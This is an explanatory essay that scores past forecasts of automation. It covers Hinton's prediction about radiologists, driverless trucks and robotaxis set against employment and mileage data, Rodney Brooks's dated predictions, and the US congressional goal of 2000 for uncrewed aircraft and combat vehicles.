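"People should stop training radiologists now," Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a Toronto conference in 2016. The podcast Data Skeptic identifies the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks.) He then hedged: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

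The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction in this passage from his advice. Hinton predicted that machines would do better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026. He did not say at which parts of the job, though his confidence came from the success of neural networks with images. His advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would adopt the software quickly and would then need fewer doctors. The advice was risky because a US medical graduate trains for about five more years to become a radiologist. Closing the training programmes in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, whether or not the software was ready.

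People who repeat the forecast often make it stronger. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, recalled it as a claim that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026). Hinton had said that AI would "do better" than radiologists, and that it might take ten years.

Some of the best evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, Lång and colleagues had software score the images first. Two radiologists then read the images with the highest risk scores, and one read the rest. In 2025 the team reported that radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. One radiologist with software can therefore do at least as well as two without it on this task.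 The trial does not show that the software would do better alone, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

Many other tools have reached hospitals. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of the AI devices on its list. Most do one task on one type of image, such as detecting bleeding on a brain scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Researchers are now building broader systems. In September 2026 *Science* published a general medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba. 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) compared this development with Hinton's forecast of ten years earlier.

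Demand for radiologists did not fall. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 400 radiologists at its Minnesota site in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One hospital is weak evidence about a whole country, but the American College of Radiology also expected the national supply to grow by 26 percent over 30 years. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

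Some reports of shortages concern radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners but do not interpret the images, rather than radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, writes that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. This shortage does not bear directly on Hinton's forecast, but it does show that software for reading images leaves much of an imaging department's work unchanged.

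Hinton has partly withdrawn the forecast. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The Decoder quotes him as saying AI would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

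Hinton's clarification strengthens his prediction more than his advice to stop training radiologists. As a ten-year forecast about image analysis, the prediction was roughly right for breast screening and some other narrow tasks, but less clearly right for the full range of images a hospital radiologist reads. The five-year version was too early. Even perfect image analysis would have justified an end to training only if radiologists did little else and hospitals had no use for the time saved.

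### Trucks that drive themselves

Frey and Osborne gave drivers of heavy trucks an automation probability of 0.79, just inside their high-risk group. In a December 2016 White House report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, President Obama's economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs. They counted 1.68 million heavy truck drivers, the largest group, and put 80 to 100 percent of their jobs at risk, compared with 20 to 60 percent for drivers of light delivery trucks. They set no date, warned that the change might take years or decades, and did not subtract new jobs the technology might create.

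A demonstration two months earlier had made the threat look close. A truck equipped by Otto, a company that Uber had just bought, carried about 50,000 cans of beer some 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. The driver had steered it to the highway, and police cars escorted it. The trip showed that a truck could drive itself on a chosen stretch of road in good conditions, which is much less than a freight service requires.

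The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,585,300 heavy-truck drivers in May 2013 and 2,070,480 in May 2024, a rise of 31 percent, well above the growth in total employment. These figures exclude self-employed drivers who own their trucks. The popular reading of Frey and Osborne implied that more than half of the jobs would be gone by May 2024.

Most of the companies that set out to replace truck drivers failed. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which closed, and Embark, whose share price collapsed before another company bought it. Uber and Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, gave up on trucks, and TuSimple withdrew from the United States.

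Aurora is the leading surviving driverless truck company on American highways. In the autumn of 2025 it had five driverless trucks making regular deliveries, according to Trucking Dive. In February 2026 it announced an expansion to ten routes. TTNews' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) lists five pairs of cities, including Dallas and Houston, Fort Worth and El Paso, and Fort Worth and Phoenix, so the company appears to count each direction as a route. That month, Aurora (2026) was still preparing to launch a new model of truck "without a ride observer", which implies that an observer rode in at least some of its earlier trucks. It expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The new hardware entered commercial service at the end of July, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026).

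In the first half of 2026, Aurora's entire driverless truck service did the work of about five long-haul drivers. Its trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles by January and, as Paxton reports, 440,000 by June, an increase of about 38,000 a month. A long-haul driver who covers 100,000 miles a year drives about 8,300 a month.

Kodiak, the other main American operator, set interstate highways aside for a time to work on an easier problem. Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 it had delivered 37 trucks to the industrial company Atlas, which runs them commercially with nobody in the cab. They haul sand for oil and gas wells in what Paxton calls constrained environments. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak's trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston still carried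 a safety observer in September. The company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year and start a daily service for IKEA with five trucks on a 219-mile section of the route. In early December it was still approaching that launch, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026). A third company, PlusAI, plans a commercial launch in 2027.

If Aurora and Kodiak both meet their goals for the end of 2026, together they will have about 250 driverless trucks, or one for about every 8,000 people who drive heavy trucks for an American employer. Kodiak hopes to have 5,000 driverless trucks by the end of 2029. That would be about one for every 400 drivers, although a driverless truck can run more hours a day than a person may legally drive.

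Frey and Osborne were partly right about feasibility. Driverless trucks now carry freight on selected highways and private roads in the southern United States, within the "decade or two" they allowed. Nobody has shown that a machine can do the rest of the job, which includes driving in snow, on city streets and in unfamiliar loading yards. They were too early in saying that truck driving would "soon" be automated. The White House estimated how many jobs were at risk but set no deadline, so the growth in employment can't refute its figures. Ten years later, however, automation has directly affected only a tiny fraction of those jobs.

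### Why employers still needed people

How many jobs a machine removes depends partly on how much of the working day its task takes up. Let s be that share, r the fraction of the time that the machine saves, and D the demand for the service compared with before. If people can use the time they save for more of the same work, the number of workers needed, compared with before, is

N = D × (1 − s × r)

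Suppose software halves the time for a task that fills 40 percent of the day. Then s is 0.4 and r is 0.5, and at unchanged demand

N = 1 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

The same amount of work needs 20 percent fewer people. If demand rises by 25 percent, the number of people needed returns to its original level, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

Radiologists are in a similar situation to the example. Dhanoa and colleagues timed hospital radiologists in Vancouver for a 2013 study and found that interpreting images took up 36 percent of their working time. The rest went on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising examinations, carrying out procedures and teaching. If software cut interpretation time by 44 percent, matching the fall in readings in the Swedish trial, a hospital would need about 16 percent fewer radiologists, and a 19 percent rise in demand would offset that reduction. If software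 took over interpretation completely, demand would have to rise by 56 percent. A rise that large would take much longer, so although radiologists' employment has grown up to now, it may not continue to.

Demand also does not automatically rise enough to keep the same number of people employed. If wages were the whole cost of a scan, needing 20 percent fewer people per scan would lower the price by 20 percent, and patients would have to buy 25 percent more scans, spending the same total as before. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by 10 percent, and demand has to respond far more strongly for scans to rise by 25 percent. Huang argues that automated reading let hospitals handle more patients and so created demand for more doctors. He has an interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells the hardware. An ageing population also needs more scans, whatever their price, and the growth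 in the number of radiologists does not show how much each cause contributed.

In trucking, the formula applies only once the truck can run with nobody in the cab. A radiologist who finishes one image early can start on the next, so every minute that software saves is useful. A driver who has to stay in the cab in case something goes wrong can't drive a second truck. A system that handles 95 percent of a route may make the trip safer or less tiring, but it saves the employer almost no labour. The few situations it can't handle therefore matter much more for truck drivers' jobs than their share of the driving time would suggest.

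Those situations have proved hard on highways, which engineers once expected to be easier than city streets. Paxton points out that a truck travels fast and needs a long distance to stop, so it has to recognise hazards far ahead, and a mistake can be catastrophic. A truck that breaks down may also block several lanes, and the law requires somebody to put out warning signals on the road, which a truck with an empty cab can't do. Aurora had to find a replacement for this small manual task before it could expand.

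Rules and liability slowed both technologies in different ways. A radiologist usually signs the report and is responsible for a missed tumour, so a hospital still needs the doctor even where software reads scans well. In trucking, the rules determine where a company may operate. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed. Kodiak and Aurora received the permits. Both companies do most of their driving in Texas, which let them start much earlier.

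Growing demand would also protect drivers less than it protects radiologists. Each additional scan still brings some work for a radiologist, even when software speeds up the reading, but if driverless trucks make freight cheaper, the additional loads need no driver on that route. Those loads would create work for people who load the trucks, repair them or drive the local stretches at each end, and some long-haul drivers might move into those jobs.

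## Driverless cars

Between 2012 and 2016, carmakers, technology companies and officials forecast that driverless cars would be in ordinary use by about 2020. They are now in ordinary use in some cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Houston, where anyone with a phone can hail a car with no one in the driver's seat. The service opened to the public in those cities three, seven and nine years later, respectively, than Google's co-founder had forecast. Forecasts that most trips would be driverless by now were much further off, since driverless taxis account for about one in every 17,000 miles that vehicles travel on American roads.

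### What the forecasters expected

Forecasts of driverless cars are much older than Google's project. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2022) repeats a list of General Motors' promises that the historian Peter Norton compiled. At the 1939 World's Fair, the company promised autonomous vehicles by 1960. It promised them again at the 1964 fair, and in 2010 it gave the date as 2030. By 2012, working prototypes were on public roads, and most forecasters named dates less than ten years away. The table lists fifteen of the best-known forecasts, with the SAE level that each forecaster named or implied.

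| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Level | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Up to 75% of cars on the road will be autonomous | 4–5 | 2040 |
| Sept 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | "Ordinary people" will be able to experience a driverless car within five years | 4 | 2017 |
| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" in several models | 4 | 2020 |
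| Nov 2013 | Morgan Stanley, a bank | Cars with complete self-driving capability, then wide adoption from about 2026 | 4–5 | About 2022 |
| From 2013 | Todd Litman, a transport planner | Roughly 30–50% of travel | 4–5 | 2040s |
| Jan 2014 | IHS, a market research company | Yearly sales of 230,000 self-driving cars, rising to 11.8 million | 3–5 | 2025, 2035 |
| May 2014 | Travis Kalanick, head of Uber | A transition lasting several decades | 4–5 | 2035 |
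| Sept 2014 | Mary Barra, head of General Motors | A Cadillac that steers itself on highways | 2 | 2016 |
| Sept 2015 | Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 4 | 2025 |
| Autumn 2015 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Full autonomy in about three years | 5 | 2018 |
| Dec 2015 | Elon Musk | Complete autonomy in about two years | 5 | 2017 |
| Dec 2015 | Baidu, a Chinese technology company | Driverless vehicles on the road in three years, mass production in five | 4 | 2018, 2020 |
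| June 2016 | Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley | Cars that can drive in every situation | 5 | 2075 |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | A high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing | 4 | 2021 |
| Sept 2016 | John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars, then the near-end of private cars in major US cities | 4 | 2021, 2025 |

Musk repeated his forecast so often that later accounts differ on when he made it. In the autumn of 2015 he told the Danish newspaper *Børsen* that full autonomy was about three years away, and that regulators might need another one to three years to approve it. In December he told *Fortune* that it was about two years away, which put the expected date roughly a year earlier than his autumn forecast had.

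Some of these claims were more modest than they sound. Brin spoke at Google's headquarters as California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars. He promised that people would be able to ride in driverless cars, but not that they would be able to own them. Barra's forecast covered only driver assistance. Ford's announcement was partly a target, but it also counts as a forecast because the company's chief executive, Mark Fields, said the 2021 launch would happen.

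The analysts were mostly thinking of cars that people would buy. IHS included cars that a person could also drive. In June 2016 it nearly doubled its forecast of sales in 2035, to 21 million.

The cautious forecasters gave reasons that still look sound. Shladover, who had worked on automated highways since the 1980s, distinguished a car that could drive anywhere from systems for limited settings, such as slow shuttles, which he expected much sooner. Litman argued from earlier inventions such as automatic transmissions and airbags, which took decades to reach most cars on the road because people keep cars for a long time. It is harder to be sure that Kalanick meant what he said. Within a year of his remark he had hired dozens of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, and in September 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in Pittsburgh in self-driving cars with a safety driver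 at the wheel.

### From one suburb to fifteen cities

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel, but this was a single demonstration. In autumn 2017 Google's project, by then called Waymo, began regular tests with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. When it started a paid service there in December 2018, the cars had safety drivers.

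In October 2020 Waymo let members of the public in the Chandler area hail a car with no driver. The service was tiny. Waymo was aiming for 100 rides a week by the end of that year, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had just passed their first million miles without a driver.

Waymo then grew quickly. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, and in June 2024 the company dropped its waiting list there. The weekly totals for 2023 and 2025 in the table below come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The February 2026 figure comes from Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and the last figure, which covers only California, comes from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

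| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| September 2026, California only | 357,000 |

In the second quarter of 2026, about 60 percent of Waymo's driverless miles were in California. If California had the same share of its rides in September, Waymo gave roughly 590,000 rides a week nationwide.

By the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities, Hong reports, and listed 15 more as "up next". According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), it doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. But a December 2025 recall over how its cars behaved around school buses covered about 3,000 vehicles.

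Several of its rivals failed. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020 and, as Brooks noted at the time, handed over $400 million with it. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Argo and Cruise had both already run cars with nobody inside on public streets, so they failed after showing that the technology could work in a limited area.

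Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. It sent out the first cars without an employee in January 2026, but the Austin fleet as a whole did not appear to be driving without supervision until August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla put its total for July at 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and said it had reached a million about six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), a distance Waymo's cars drive in less than two days.

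In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. That would be a tenfold increase in three months. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, wrote that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, and the company planned to start in Miami on December 10.

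Chinese companies also introduced driverless taxis. Baidu began charging for rides with nobody in the driver's seat in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. In October 2025 it reported 250,000 driverless rides a week, about the number Waymo had reached that April. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis, and WeRide has expanded to Abu Dhabi.

### One mile in 17,000

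Zimmer and the IEEE made forecasts about the share of rides or cars, so the number of cities is the wrong measure for them. The United States publishes enough data to estimate the driverless share of all driving. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 in its five largest areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its figures for the end of March add up to 220.6 million, so its cars drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) puts travel on all American roads in those three months at 862.6 billion miles. The share is

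50.7 million / 862.6 billion ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006 percent

This leaves out Waymo's newer cities and other companies' cars. Even if they doubled the total, which is unlikely given Tesla's figures, the share would be about one mile in 8,500.

In California, where Waymo is busiest, the share is higher. Hubbard reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter. If Californians drove as much in each of those months as in June, driverless cars accounted for 0.04 percent of the miles. But 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles had no rider, because the car was waiting for a booking or on its way to a customer. The share falls to 0.02 percent, or one mile in about 5,000, if only miles with a passenger are counted.

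Driverless cars' share of American driving would have to double about thirteen times to reach half. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 250,000 to 400,000 in the ten months to February 2026, a rate that doubles them every fifteen months. If driverless travel kept growing at that rate, it would reach half of all miles in about 2042. New technologies seldom grow so steadily for so long, and growth has already slowed. eWeek calculated that Waymo could have a million weekly rides by early 2026 if it kept growing as it had from 2023 to 2025, but it had a little over 400,000.

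For the IEEE's forecast of 75 percent by 2040 to come true, the driverless share would have to double about once a year from now on. Taxis alone are unlikely to achieve that. A software update that made millions of privately owned cars driverless, which Musk has promised for years, could speed up the change.

### How the forecasts scored

The next table shows how the forecasts whose dates have passed turned out. The second column shows whether, by the due date, any company had a car that could do what the forecast described, and the third shows whether customers were using it. A delay marked "so far" is still growing.

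| Forecast and due date | Feasible? | Deployed? | Share of travel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barra, 2016 | Yes | No | No claim | 1 year |
| Brin, 2017 | Yes, in tests | No | No claim | 3 years in Phoenix, 7 in San Francisco, 9 in Houston |
| Musk, 2017 | No | No | No claim | 9 years so far |
| Musk, 2018 | No | No | No claim | 8 years so far |
| Baidu, 2018 | Yes, in tests | Only slow shuttles | No claim | 4 years for taxis |
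| Nissan, 2020 | Not in cars for sale | No | No claim | 6 years so far |
| Ford, 2021 | Yes, at Waymo | Not by Ford | No claim | 5 years so far |
| Zimmer, 2021 | Only in small areas | No | Far below half | 5 years so far |
| Morgan Stanley, 2022 | Only in small areas | A few taxi services | No claim for 2022 | 4 years so far |
| Foxx, 2025 | Yes | In several countries | No claim | None |
| IHS, 2025 | Yes, as taxis | A few thousand taxis | Far below forecast | 1 year so far |

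Brin's forecast that ordinary people would be able to ride in a driverless car came true first in the Phoenix suburbs, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry. Even there, under the easiest conditions, it came true three years later than he predicted. It took considerably longer elsewhere, and in most American cities it has still not come true.

Whether Musk's forecasts have since come true depends on what "complete autonomy" means. If it means a car that can drive itself wherever a person could, no company has one. If it only means that a Tesla can carry passengers without supervision in at least one area, Tesla achieved it in 2026, about eight years after the later of his two dates.

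Baidu could claim to have met its first target date, because in July 2018 it announced mass production of a small driverless bus. The bus ran slowly in parks and on other closed sites. Baidu's first fully driverless taxis came four years later.

Ford forecast that it would run a Level 4 taxi service by 2021. It did not, although Waymo was running a small one by then.

Zimmer's forecast overstated the amount of change more than any other. He predicted that most Lyft rides would be autonomous by 2021, but Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota that year. Most households in nearly every large American city still owned a car in 2025.

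IHS's forecast of 230,000 sales in 2025 was also far too high if the cars had to be driverless. Waymo had about 3,000 cars at the end of that year, and the main Chinese companies had a few thousand more in total. The forecast would have been too low if it had included all cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision.

Driver assistance arrived close to schedule, because a supervising driver can handle whatever the system can't. General Motors began selling a Cadillac with hands-free driving in autumn 2017, about a year late.

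Foxx's forecast was the most accurate of those that named a date before 2026, though "all over the world" is vague enough to make it easier to count as correct. He allowed ten years and did not say how many people would be using the cars.

Most of the companies and analysts, including Nissan, IHS and Morgan Stanley, were also wrong to expect cars for private buyers, because the first driverless cars were taxis. A private buyer wants a car that can go wherever the family goes, while a taxi company can keep its cars inside a familiar area, maintain the sensors itself and spread the cost of an expensive vehicle over many rides a day.

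### Why it took longer

#### Rare events

A short demonstration reveals very little about how often a car will fail. Suppose that a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. The chance that it completes a 100-mile demonstration without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A car that is much too dangerous to use without a driver will therefore pass nine such demonstrations in ten. Human drivers are far safer. They are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, by the benchmark Waymo uses for its five areas. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles by October 2010, about half the distance a typical driver covers between injury crashes.

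Unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress on the road, account for most of the gap between the demonstration and the standard. Each is rare, but there are too many kinds for engineers to list in advance. In 2021 Brooks thought the delay had a simpler cause, since companies were still struggling with "some pretty common aspects of normal driving".

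#### The cost of proving safety

Even a company with a safe car needs an enormous amount of driving to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To be 95 percent confident that a car's rate is below λ, a company has to drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

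m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. No company could have gathered that evidence by 2020, and after a major software change the earlier miles might no longer count.

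Waymo's total reached almost exactly this distance in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't satisfy the formula because Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes over the 271 million miles, while its own cars were in about 180. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are about 58 and 3. Waymo made these comparisons itself, though it publishes the crash reports behind them. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. These differences would have to be very large to reverse reductions of 82 and 95 percent. By 2026 there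 was good evidence that a driverless car could be safer than a human driver on the streets where Waymo runs, whereas there was almost none in 2017, when Brin's five years ran out.

#### One city at a time

Waymo opens each city separately, whereas a person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Boston the next day. Its staff first map the streets and run the cars there with a specialist at the wheel. The cars then drive empty or carry employees. Later they take people from a waiting list, and finally anyone can book a ride.

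These steps have become much faster. In Chandler, nearly three years passed between the first tests with an empty driver's seat and the opening to the public. Waymo reports that in Dallas and Houston it took its first riders from the waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. San Diego and Tampa opened more quickly. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the company began admitting riders there at the start of September, and according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone could book from October 14, six weeks later.

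After opening in a city, Waymo still has to extend its service area to cover the rest of it. In one week of October it added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The company still seems to overestimate how fast it can expand. Hong reports that in February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, the company said new investment would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year. By the end of October it had added about nine.

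#### People behind the cars

A driverless taxi still needs staff, including remote assistants who advise a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for such help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides or one every 206 miles. In late 2023 Cruise confirmed that its cars had been sending requests for help every four or five miles. The two companies may count requests differently, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress.

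One request for help every five miles would mean several an hour for a city taxi, and the company would save little by removing the driver. With one every 206 miles, each staff member can look after many cars. The count leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or fetch them when they get stuck.

Waymo's costs remain high. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong. Those figures include the division's other businesses. Waymo has depended on outside investors as well as on Alphabet. It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Forecasters in 2016 rarely mentioned that a company would have to pay for a decade of losses, and several companies gave up before finding out whether their cars would ever make money.

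#### Two accidents

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been watching a show on her phone. Uber stopped all road tests for nine months, and Arizona barred it from testing there.

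The second accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its cars across the country and never resumed driverless taxi service.

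Each accident ended a company's lead, but regulation explains less of the delay than these events suggest. Arizona placed few limits on driverless cars and never stopped Waymo, but Waymo still didn't open its service there until October 2020. Most of the early target dates would have been missed even without the accidents. Regulation has mattered more since the cars became good enough to use, because it determines which streets and cities a company can serve. For example, California approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026.

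Waymo also still restricts its own service. Hubbard reports that the company took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed freeway driving at the end of July.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thought the industry's dates were absurd. On January 1, 2018, he published his own predictions, with dates, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He also kept a list of 23 forecasts by industry leaders that he had collected in 2017 from a website about driverless cars. By January 2022, the dates for 17 of them had passed, and by his count none of those 17 had come true. One was for fully autonomous Audis by 2017.

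In most of his own predictions, Brooks said that something would not happen before a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster who names very late dates can look right for a long time. The table compares his main predictions about driverless cars in the United States with what has happened since.

| Prediction | Not before | Record to late 2026 |
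|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in a major city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, if the Phoenix suburbs don't count as a major city |
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Has not happened |
| Taxi services in ten major cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Open: Waymo is in 15 |
| Taxi service in a major city with pick-up anywhere in a limited area | 2032 | Too late by about eight years |
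| Taxi services on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

His 2021 scorecard gives the year for the first prediction as 2022 and his 2022 scorecard gives it as 2021, but the difference hardly affects the result. He also expected people in the ten cities to drive the same cars at other times, which Waymo's customers can't do.

Brooks was most clearly wrong about driverless taxis that pick people up wherever they are. He expected them to arrive at least ten years after driverless services with fixed stops, but Waymo skipped fixed stops almost entirely. By June 2024, anyone could order one of its cars to addresses across San Francisco, eight years before the earliest date Brooks had thought possible.

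He could object that these cars are not driverless. In his scorecards he refused to count the Chandler service because remote staff watched over the cars, and by that rule Waymo's present service might not count either. SAE's definitions are more favorable to Waymo, because they treat a car that requests advice as still driving itself. His rule made more sense in 2021, when Waymo would not say whether each overseer handled more than one car, than it does now that the cars drive 206 miles between requests.

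Brooks was too optimistic about approaches he favoured. He expected reserved freeway lanes and garages where cars park themselves to come first, because both seemed achievable within a few years. He later admitted that hardly anyone was working on them, since companies had put their money into cars that needed no special roads. He therefore took little credit for predicting that no reserved lane would open before 2021.

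Brooks forecast the short term much better than Musk did. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed at the end of that year, and there were none. But the industry's failures led Brooks to revise his views in the wrong direction. In January 2022 he wrote that progress would be "even slower" than he had thought four years earlier, and that his date for the first restricted taxi service would probably turn out to be "wildly optimistic". Within two and a half years San Francisco had an unrestricted service, and between May 2023 and February 2026 Waymo's weekly rides grew fortyfold.

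## The US target of one-third uncrewed aircraft and combat vehicles

In October 2000, the US Congress set the armed forces two goals. One-third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, were to be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Both dates passed with no uncrewed stealth bombers or robot tanks in service. The goals were targets rather than forecasts, but several officials and executives said at the time that they were achievable, and later writers often described them as a mandate.

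### What Congress wrote

The idea came from John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to Inside Defense, he called at a budget hearing for uncrewed systems to replace a third of all tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years. By March 2000 he had limited the aircraft target to deep-strike aircraft and extended the deadline for ground vehicles to 15 years, according to Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). He mainly wanted to avoid casualties. No American had died in combat in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, and Warner thought the country would "never again permit" losses like those in Korea or Vietnam.

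The U.S. Congress wrote the goals into section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, part of *Public Law 106–398* (2000). The section begins "It shall be a goal of the Armed Forces" and sets no penalty for failure. Its only firm requirements were that the Secretary of Defense report on schedules and costs by the end of January 2001 and that DARPA spend $100 million on the work.

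The definitions made the goals narrower than they sound. The deep-strike fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 uncrewed aircraft that could get through fully working air defences. The goal for ground combat vehicles covered only those the Army would buy through a new programme, Future Combat Systems. The uncrewed machines could be remote-controlled rather than autonomous, but they had to be reusable, which ruled out cruise missiles.

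Later accounts often left out these limits. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described the goal as a mandate covering one in three future Army systems. Future Intelligence's *Robot warriors take over the battlefield* (2006) said the Pentagon planned for robots to make up a third of its "fighting strength" by 2015. In 2020 FedScoop gave the goal as 30 percent of all Army vehicles.

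### Strike aircraft in 2010

When Warner made his proposal, Boeing was already developing an uncrewed aircraft to bomb air-defence sites, and Congress's money sped up this work. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001) gives the aim as demonstrating that such an aircraft could carry out strike missions effectively and affordably in about 2010, a much more modest goal than equipping a third of a fleet.

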